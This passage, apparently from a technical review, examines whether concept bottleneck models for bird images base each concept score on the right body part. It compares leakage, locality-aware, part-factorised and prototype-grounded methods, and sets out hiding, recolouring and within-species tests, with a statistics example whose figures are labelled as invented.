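Weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced leakage to 0.5 at best, and only by making the network less accurate. Adversarial training, which adds a loss for deliberately altered images, left leakage between 0.6 and 0.9 and made it worse in networks with few layers. Stopping training early didn't help either. Networks trained for at least 30 passes through the data had perfect concept accuracy but a leakage of at least 0.9, and no shorter training time gave both perfect accuracy and low leakage.

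The methods failed to remove the network's sensitivity to strange pixels. These failures provide little evidence about class lookup, because the drawings don't allow that shortcut.

### Encouraging each score to look in the right place

The locality-aware CBM of Jeon and colleagues changes the training loss to influence where each concept score comes from. It has one prototype per concept, a learned vector that should resemble the image features of, say, a black beak. On CUB, training works as follows:

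1. Cut the photograph into patches, and let CLIP score how well each patch matches each concept's description.
2. For each patch, take the seven best-matching concepts and compare the patch's features with their prototypes.
3. Keep the three closest prototypes. Over all patches, this gives each concept a map of the places that resemble it.
4. Penalise the network if the places that influence a concept's score differ from that map.

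Jeon and colleagues compared the highlighted area for each concept with an annotated point and box on the part. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Species accuracy | Point inside highlighted area | Overlap as share of combined area | Share of box covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard label-free CBM | 73.2 | 65.3 | 28.3 | 37.6 |
| VLG-CBM | 76.5 | 53.8 | 22.7 | 30.6 |
| Locality-aware CBM | 75.2 | 72.4 | 29.7 | 51.2 |

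The model is about one point less accurate than VLG-CBM and two points more accurate than the standard model. Its localisation looks better, but probably partly because it highlights larger areas. These areas cover much more of the box than the standard model's do, but their overlap with the box as a share of the combined area hardly rises. A larger area is also more likely to contain the annotated point.

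The evaluation also favours this model because Jeon and colleagues produced the highlighted areas with Grad-CAM, an earlier version of Grad-CAM++, and the penalty in step 4 acts on almost the same quantity. In the deletion test, which is more independent, the model's advantage over the standard one was only 8 percentage points on birds. It was larger on skin disease, where the locality-aware model kept 66% of its score without the lesion, 15 points less than the standard model.

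A score can still depend on the rest of the bird, because the network averages its features over the whole image before predicting the concepts. The prototypes may also carry species information, because part of their training is a second task in which the network predicts the species from them. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the method also inherits CLIP's biases.

### Allowing each score to read only one part

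*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) builds the restriction into the network. DINOv3, a pretrained image network that is left unchanged, produces features for each patch in a 32 by 32 grid over the photograph. The model has 12 part queries, one each for the beak, the wing, the tail and so on. Each query gives every patch a weight, and the weighted average of the patch features becomes that part's token. A fixed table assigns each of 293 attributes to one part token, so the model predicts "black wing" from the wing token alone. It predicts the remaining 19 attributes, for size and shape, from a separate token for the whole bird.

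This alone doesn't make the wing token describe the wing. If two queries swapped places, the attributes could adapt and the concept loss would stay the same. Ramachandram therefore starts each query near the average position of its part and adds an *alignment loss*, which pulls the centre of the query's weights towards the part's keypoint in photographs that have one.

To measure grounding, he checked how often the patch with the largest weight was within one patch of the keypoint. A randomly chosen patch would be that close about 1% of the time.

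| Training photographs with keypoints | Largest weight near the part (%) | Species accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 86.4 |
| about 27 | 52.8 | 88.5 |
| about 54 | 60.1 | 88.7 |
| about 539 | 67.0 | 88.8 |
| 5,394 | 70.4 | 88.9 |

Providing keypoints for 27 photographs has three-quarters of the effect of providing them for all the photographs. In one example photograph, the weights for the tail and belly drift towards the head without keypoints, but move to the correct parts when keypoints are provided for 27 photographs.

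Grounding does not reduce accuracy here. Without keypoints, accuracy is about 2.5 points below the fully supervised baseline in the results, although the abstract claims it stays within a point. The fixed table's effect on accuracy is unknown because every version of the model uses it.

The model without keypoints learned from image-level labels, weighted by the annotators' certainty, and each attribute could read only one token. It still looked in the wrong place most of the time, although its species accuracy was 86%. So neither image-level labels nor a fixed table of parts is enough to make a model use the right part, and a model can be accurate without doing so.

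Even a wing token that attends to the wing may contain information about the head, because DINOv3 is a transformer, in which patches exchange information before the part queries read them. Ramachandram says that "a concept cannot read outside its assigned part token", which is true, but the token itself can carry information from pixels outside the part. His evaluation doesn't include hiding or recolouring parts, which would show how much this matters.

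### Masking everything else

Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, give a stronger guarantee by removing the rest of the picture first. A segmentation network cuts out each part, such as the hair in a photograph of a face. The model compares the cut-out with a set of prototypes, which are real cut-outs from the training images, each with its own list of concept values. The probability of concept $j$ is

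$$P(c_j = 1 \mid x) = \sum_m q(m \mid x)\, \pi_{mj}$$

where $q(m \mid x)$ is how strongly the cut-out $x$ matches prototype $m$, and $\pi_{mj}$ is the probability of concept $j$ for that prototype.

People can inspect and correct the prototypes. In one test, Colamonaco and colleagues mislabelled 30% of the handwritten 3s and 4s in the training data as other digits. Correcting the resulting prototypes by hand raised concept accuracy from 92.8% to 97.8%. They don't report a localisation score, but on faces the masking prevents the "grey hair" score from depending on the mouth.

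On faces, accuracy was moderately lower than for an ordinary CBM. Concept accuracy, averaged over present and absent labels, was 78.5% instead of 81.3%, and class accuracy was 83.0% instead of 84.0%. The difference could come from masking the context or from having only 120 prototypes to choose from, since both changed at once.

On CUB, Colamonaco and colleagues treated the whole image as one part and used features from a network they had already trained to predict both the species and the concepts. The model matched the ordinary CBM, with 90.0% concept accuracy against 89.9%, and 63.4% species accuracy against 63.6%. Because they didn't divide the birds into parts, these results are no evidence that the model uses the relevant part to predict each concept.

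The CUB version comes close to a class lookup by design. The formula above has the same form as the one for an ideal lookup, with 350 whole-bird prototypes in place of 200 species. The model finds the most similar birds and returns their attributes. It could have separate prototypes for male and female goldfinches, but it cannot check the crown separately from the rest of the bird. It still does as well as an ordinary CBM, which confirms that the usual accuracy figures show little about whether a model reads parts.

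### Why the right place may not be enough

A score can depend only on the right part and still depend on the wrong property of that part. The part-factorised model predicts 27 attributes from the beak token, including the bill's shape, length and colour. If most orange bills in the training set are cone-shaped, the "cone-shaped bill" score may depend on the colour. Painting an orange bill grey would then lower the shape score.

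Similarly, one of Colamonaco and colleagues' face prototypes is a patch of skin associated with the concepts "heavy makeup", "no beard" and "pale skin". A face that matches it because of the makeup also gets a high score for "no beard". Masking the hair and lips can't prevent this, because both properties belong to the skin.

Restricting the bill-shape score to the bill stops the network from using other parts, such as the feet, but it can still look up the class. A puffin's bill is so distinctive that a network that sees only the bill could recognise the puffin and return the bill shape listed for the species.

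The part-factorised model shows that scores can carry a lot of class information even when the model mostly uses the right parts. Ramachandram compared joint training with sequential training, in which no class loss reaches the concept predictor, and used keypoints in both.

| Training | Species accuracy (%) | Largest weight near the part (%) | Mutual information between concepts and class |
|---|---|---|---|
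| Joint | 89.0 | 70.8 | 0.660 |
| Sequential | 77.1 | 64.2 | 0.321 |

The jointly trained model uses the right part slightly more often than the sequential model, but its concept scores contain about twice as much information about the species. Corrupting half the concepts at random barely affected the joint model's accuracy but nearly destroyed the sequential model's. Ramachandram concludes that the joint model puts extra class information into the exact size of its scores.

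In the card experiments, the "four of clubs" score in the class-level set depended mainly on the correct card, but Furby and colleagues could accurately predict from that score alone whether the six and nine of diamonds were present.

One response is to restrict the information in a concept score as well as the image region it is computed from. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a component that predicts a concept may also encode other information. They add a loss that penalises information irrelevant to the concept. This should reduce leakage, but it wouldn't prevent class lookup on CUB, because a perfect lookup reproduces the concept labels exactly and leaves no extra information to penalise.

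### Causes that changed together

Co-occurrence has the clearest support of the possible causes. When the hands varied, ordinary CBMs used the right card even though they had access to the whole input. That access therefore makes the shortcut possible but doesn't explain why a network learns it.

The effect of wrong labels is harder to judge because none of these experiments isolated it. Switching CUB from class-level to image-level labels weakens the tie between concepts and species, but also adds individual annotators' mistakes. That may be why the switch only slightly improved the patch-limited model of Saralajew and colleagues. Other changes to the architecture are also hard to interpret. Smaller patches hide the rest of the bird but also show each part less clearly. The CBM with a separate network for each concept mostly predicted "absent".

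Playing cards would allow a cleaner test. One could keep the random hands and make a fifth of the labels wrong, either at random or according to the class. In the second version, every flush would have the label "nine of diamonds" whether or not the picture showed one. If only the mistakes that follow the class drew the scores away from the right card, the trouble with CUB's majority vote would be that its mistakes depend on the species, not simply that some of its labels are wrong.

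## How should one test a given model, and what would each result show?

Suppose a researcher has a trained CBM and wants to know what its "blue crown" score depends on. The model might use the crown (part reading), other parts that tend to go with a blue crown (correlated-part reading), or the species (class lookup). The table shows how the score for a Blue Jay should behave in five tests under each account. A dagger marks cells in the same row that agree, which means the researcher can't use that test to tell those accounts apart.

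| Test | Part reading | Correlated-part reading | Class lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the crown | Falls a lot | Hardly changes † | Hardly changes † |
| Hide another part | Hardly changes † | Falls if the model infers the crown from that part | Hardly changes † |
| Recolour the crown yellow | Falls, and "yellow crown" rises | Stays high † | Stays high † |
| Keep the blue crown but turn the rest of the bird into a cardinal | Stays high | Falls † | Falls † |
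| Use a jay whose crown isn't blue | Low | High if the rest of the jay is typical † | High † |

These predictions are for pure cases and assume that the bird stays recognisable after the edit. The predictions for correlated-part reading and class lookup are the same in every row except the one for hiding another part. Even there, both would produce little change if the model combines many correlated parts. So these tests are much better at showing whether a score depends on the crown than at showing what it depends on instead.

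A careful choice of birds can help show how a model predicts crown colour. For example, nine of ten similar sparrow species might have brown crowns, while the tenth, recognisable by its dark bill, has a grey one. If we recolour the grey crown blue, a model that reads the crown would predict "blue", one that looks up the class's usual crown colour would predict "grey", and one that infers the colour from correlated parts would predict "brown", because most birds with that body have brown crowns. The test can't perfectly separate the last two, since a model could learn that a dark bill goes with a grey crown, and if only one species has a dark bill, that is hardly different from recognising the species.

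A sensible order is to check the labels, measure the baseline, hide parts, recolour them, and then compare birds of the same species, because the later results are hard to interpret without the earlier ones.

### Check the labels

A tester should first find out whether the model learned from class-level or image-level labels, and then choose concepts that name a definite part and that people can judge by eye. Bogani and colleagues, for example, left out concepts that seemed open to interpretation, such as the predominant colour of the body. Some CUB concepts cover more than one part. Saralajew and colleagues map "upperparts" to both the back and the crown, so recolouring the crown may properly change the upperparts score, and the back can't serve as an unrelated part when testing that concept.

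Someone also has to check the photographs by eye, because class-level and image-level labels disagree on about 18% of image–concept pairs and either can be wrong. Two people could independently record each crown's colour, or note that it isn't visible. Photographs where the crown matches the species' class-level label are suitable for editing. Photographs where it visibly differs are rarer and more useful, because they allow a comparison within the species without any editing.

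### Measure the baseline

The next step is to run the model on the unedited photographs and save the predicted species and all 112 concept scores, taken before the network converts them to values between 0 and 1. It also helps to check which part of each photograph reaches the network, because no score can depend on a tail outside the crop. Saralajew and colleagues note that the standard preparation of images for a CEM can cut off parts of the bird.

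Concept accuracy alone is a poor baseline. The plain CBM that Saralajew and colleagues trained on image-level labels got about 80% of those labels right. But when given one photograph with a concept and one without it, the model scored the concept higher in the photograph that had it only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The baseline should also include how often the model predicts a yellow crown for unedited birds without one. If it does so for 5% of unedited Blue Jays, a 5% rate for jays edited to have a yellow crown is no sign that the model detects the change.

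### Hide parts

The basic test is to cover the bird's crown in the image and measure how far the model's "blue crown" score falls, then repeat this with an unrelated part and a random place as controls. The choice of control matters because covering the crown may remove more information about the species than covering the tail does. If so, covering the crown would lower the score more than covering the tail, even in a model that infers crown color from the species instead of reading it from the crown.

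Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, deal with a similar problem in networks that classify everyday objects. To find out whether such a network relies more on shape or on texture, researchers damage each in turn and compare the losses in accuracy. A larger loss may only mean that they did more damage. Jiang and colleagues therefore measure the damage separately:

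$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{damaged}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $J$ is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, computed from fixed image features that don't come from the network under test. An earlier study that did not match the damage suggested that convolutional networks rely more on shape. Jiang and colleagues tested five convolutional networks at equal damage, and all five relied more on texture.

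For birds, the categories would be species. One could enlarge the cover on the tail until it made the species as hard to recognise as the cover on the crown did. If covering the crown still lowered the "blue crown" score much more than covering the tail, it would be harder to attribute the difference to the bird becoming less recognisable.

The model's other scores provide another control. Leaving out a constant, a standard CBM computes the score for concept $j$, before squeezing, as

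$$s_j = \lVert w_j \rVert \, \lVert h(x) \rVert \cos\theta_j$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of image features, $w_j$ holds the concept's weights, and $\theta_j$ is the angle between them. If a cover shortens $h(x)$, it pulls every score towards zero, whatever the cover hides. The effect could be large. In a standard CBM that Saralajew and colleagues examined, photographs with longer feature vectors tended to have more scores near their limits (a correlation of 0.575). A fall in the crown score is therefore better evidence about the crown if the scores for the bill, wings and legs fall proportionally less.

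Recolouring the crown is still worthwhile even if hiding it barely changes the score. Jiang and colleagues explain that removing a cue shows how much the network depends on it, while making two cues conflict shows which has more influence on the output. They add that a network may still encode the less influential cue.

### Recolour the crown: a worked example

The results in this example are invented. A researcher chooses 20 photographs of each of 20 species, 400 in total. The crown is clearly visible in every photograph, and the model reports its colour correctly. She then makes the edits described earlier for real photographs. In one copy of each photograph, she repaints the crown in a colour that the species lacks. As controls, she paints an equally large area of the back that same colour in a second copy and repaints the crown in its original colour in a third.

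*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses a control like the repainted crown to test models that answer questions about pictures. An image editor removes an object from a picture and, as a control, separately processes the same picture with an instruction to preserve it. Removing the object changed the models' answers more than the control did. Only 36% of the candidate edits for one dataset and 41% for the other passed the paper's automatic checks. If edits to crowns failed as often, the researcher would need about a thousand candidates to get 400.

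People should then name the crown colour and the species in the edited pictures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, examined a well-known set of pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. With all their usual categories available, networks identified the shape correctly in only 4% of cases on average and the texture in 21%. If neither cue is easy to recognise, the answers are poor evidence of which one a network relies on. An edit can also change more than it should. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the textures in those pictures also contained colour and pieces of outline. Repainting a crown could similarly erase its stripes.

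For each version, the researcher finds the crown colour with the highest score. She records it as "old" or "new" if it is one of those two colours and scores above 0.5, and as "neither" otherwise. She includes all the crown colours because, as Kim and colleagues show, allowing only two answers can make a network seem to have recognised something it didn't. She also notes how often the old and new colours both score above 0.5, which this table doesn't show.

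| Version | Old colour | New colour | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Crown repainted in its original colour | 360 (90%) | 8 (2%) | 32 (8%) |
| Back recoloured | 340 (85%) | 20 (5%) | 40 (10%) |
| Crown recoloured | 180 (45%) | 140 (35%) | 80 (20%) |

The originals are all correct because she selected them that way, so any disturbance can only lower the rate for the old colour. The fair comparison is therefore between the recoloured crown and the recoloured back:

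- old colour: 45 − 85 = −40 percentage points
- new colour: 35 − 5 = +30 points
- neither: 20 − 10 = +10 points.

The model reports the new colour 30 percentage points more often when it is on the crown than when it is on the back. Without the control, the tester would have attributed a 35-point increase to the crown.

### How certain is the 30-point effect?

The 400 photographs are not independent tests, because all the photographs of one species show much the same bill and wings, and a model that ignores the crown on one Blue Jay will probably ignore it on the next. Treating such data points as independent is a mistake statisticians call *pseudoreplication*. Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication*, call it a pervasive problem in biological research. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives a simple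 remedy. If ten rats each do a test on three days, averaging each rat's three results leaves one value per rat.

Here, each species should contribute one value. Let $d_s$ be the rate of "new colour" with a recoloured crown minus the rate with a recoloured back, for species $s$. Suppose that $d_s$ is 0.60 in 8 species and 0.10 in the other 12, so the mean $\bar d$ is 0.30. With $m = 20$ species, the standard error is

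$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_s (d_s - \bar d)^2} = \sqrt{\frac{8 \times 0.30^2 + 12 \times 0.20^2}{20 \times 19}} \approx 0.056$$

For 20 species, a 95% interval extends about 2.09 standard errors either way, which gives 18 to 42 points.

Suppose she wrongly treats the photographs as independent. If 120 of them switch to the new colour only when the crown changes, and the other 280 make no difference to the comparison, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7 / 400} \approx 0.023$. The interval would be about 25 to 35 points, less than half as wide as it should be. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found errors of similar size in tests of language models. When many questions concerned the same passage of text, the correct standard error was up to about three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

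More photographs of the same species would hardly help. Having 40 of each species instead of 20 would shrink the margin from 12 points to about 11. Spreading 400 photographs over 80 species, five of each, would shrink it to about 7, assuming the new species vary as much as these do.

This calculation treats the 20 species as a sample of the birds that the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that whether to group data in this way depends on the design of the sample or the experiment. If she cares only about these 20 species, the differences between them are part of the answer, not a source of uncertainty. To draw a conclusion about a training method rather than one model, she also needs to train several models.

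### Three possible results

The same experiment could have come out differently. The table compares the mixed result above with two clearer ones, all in per cent.

| Result | Old colour | New colour | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back recoloured (control) | 85 | 5 | 10 |
| Crown recoloured: mostly new | 4 | 86 | 10 |
| Crown recoloured: mostly old | 84 | 6 | 10 |
| Crown recoloured: mixed | 45 | 35 | 20 |

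If the model mostly predicts the new colour, the visible crown usually determines its prediction, though the rest of the bird may still contribute a little. The model might also infer the crown's colour when the crown is hidden, so there is reason to read this result together with the hiding test.

If the model mostly reports the old colour, evidence from elsewhere in the image outweighs the crown. The crown may still have an influence too weak to change the reported colour, so the researcher should check the model's raw scores, before they are squeezed. This result doesn't show whether the model infers the colour from the class or from correlated parts of the bird. To find out, she could test birds like the grey-crowned sparrow.

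The mixed result could arise because the model weighs the crown against the rest of the bird in the same way in every species, or because it follows the crown in some species and not in others. The invented figures suggest the second, since the effect is 60 points in 8 species and 10 points in the other 12.

To find out why, the researcher could cover the crowns and record how confidently the model still identifies each species. If the model combines the crown with class lookup, the crown should matter least in species that the model easily recognises without it. If it combines the crown with correlated parts, the crown should matter least where similar-looking birds nearly all have the same crown colour. A species could meet both conditions, so the pattern would be evidence for one explanation but not proof.

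The rise in "neither" may reflect the tendency to answer "absent" that Bader and colleagues warn about. A ratio of new to old would not show this rise. Kim and colleagues point out that rates of 8% and 2% give the same ratio as 80% and 20%, although the second model responds to both cues far more often.

### Compare birds of one species

The last test uses unedited photos of birds that differ naturally within a species, such as male and female goldfinches. The unit of analysis is again the species, and the confidence interval may be wide because only some species have crowns that differ visibly between individuals.

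If the crown score changes with both the paint and the natural difference, while the scores for traits the birds share stay the same, this is strong evidence that the model reads the crown itself. The two tests could also give different results if painting a male goldfinch's crown red lowers the "black crown" score, but females score as high as males. Class-level labels could cause this, because they train the network to score the female's olive crown as black but don't train it to do the same for red crowns. The painted birds would then make the model look better grounded than it is on real ones.

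If males and females get different scores but painting the crown has no effect, the network may be using something else that differs between the sexes, such as the brightness of the breast. Or the paint may be too unlike feathers to affect the score, which the repainted crowns would help to reveal.

### What these tests cannot settle

If every bird in the data has the crown that its species' row lists, all three accounts can fit every photograph. No amount of such training data can then distinguish them, nor can a test set with the same pattern. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* gives the example of a dataset with cherries but no strawberries. "Red fruit" and "circular fruit" always occur together in it, so a network can learn one in place of the other without making a mistake. The paper's theorem on correlated concepts extends this to concepts that nearly always occur together.

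An edit tests only the concept it changes, and only on the images edited. Recolouring crowns gives little evidence about whether a model has learned leg colour or bill shape, and a result for 20 species with clearly visible crowns may not hold for birds seen from below. Even Bader and colleagues' benchmark covers only 17 of the usual 112 concepts.

These tests also don't reveal the order of the steps inside the network. If two networks give the same scores for every image but only one identifies the species first, no edit can tell them apart. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* likewise describes its edits as behavioural tests without direct access to the model's internal computation.

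### What to report beside accuracy

High class accuracy is weak evidence about the concepts. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which studies CBMs made by adding a concept layer to a trained network, uses random concept projections to show this. Saralajew and colleagues recommend reporting four further things:

- the species accuracy of a probe on the frozen concept scores, and the *bypass gap*, which is the model's own species accuracy minus the probe's
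- for models such as CEMs, how much class information the concept vectors contain
- how accurately a classifier can name the species from the concept annotations alone, as a reference
- for models that produce a map for each concept, how often the map peaks at the right part, or how the score responds when that part is hidden.

These measures would reveal a CEM that relies on information outside its displayed scores, or a score that ignores its part. They would not show what happens when the part is visible but contradicts the species. A report on a particular model should therefore also include:

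- whether the training labels were class-level or image-level, and how often they match what people see in the test photographs
- the change in each score when its part is hidden, beside the change for a matched control
- the rates of old, new and neither attribute for the original, control and edited images
- the number of species as well as photographs, the result for each species, and an interval calculated over species
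- how many edits the researchers discarded, and why
- concept scores for birds that naturally differ from their species' row, if the data contain any.

Miller likewise advises reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions. In the worked example, a reader can judge the strength of the evidence much better from "400 photographs from 20 species" than from "400 photographs".
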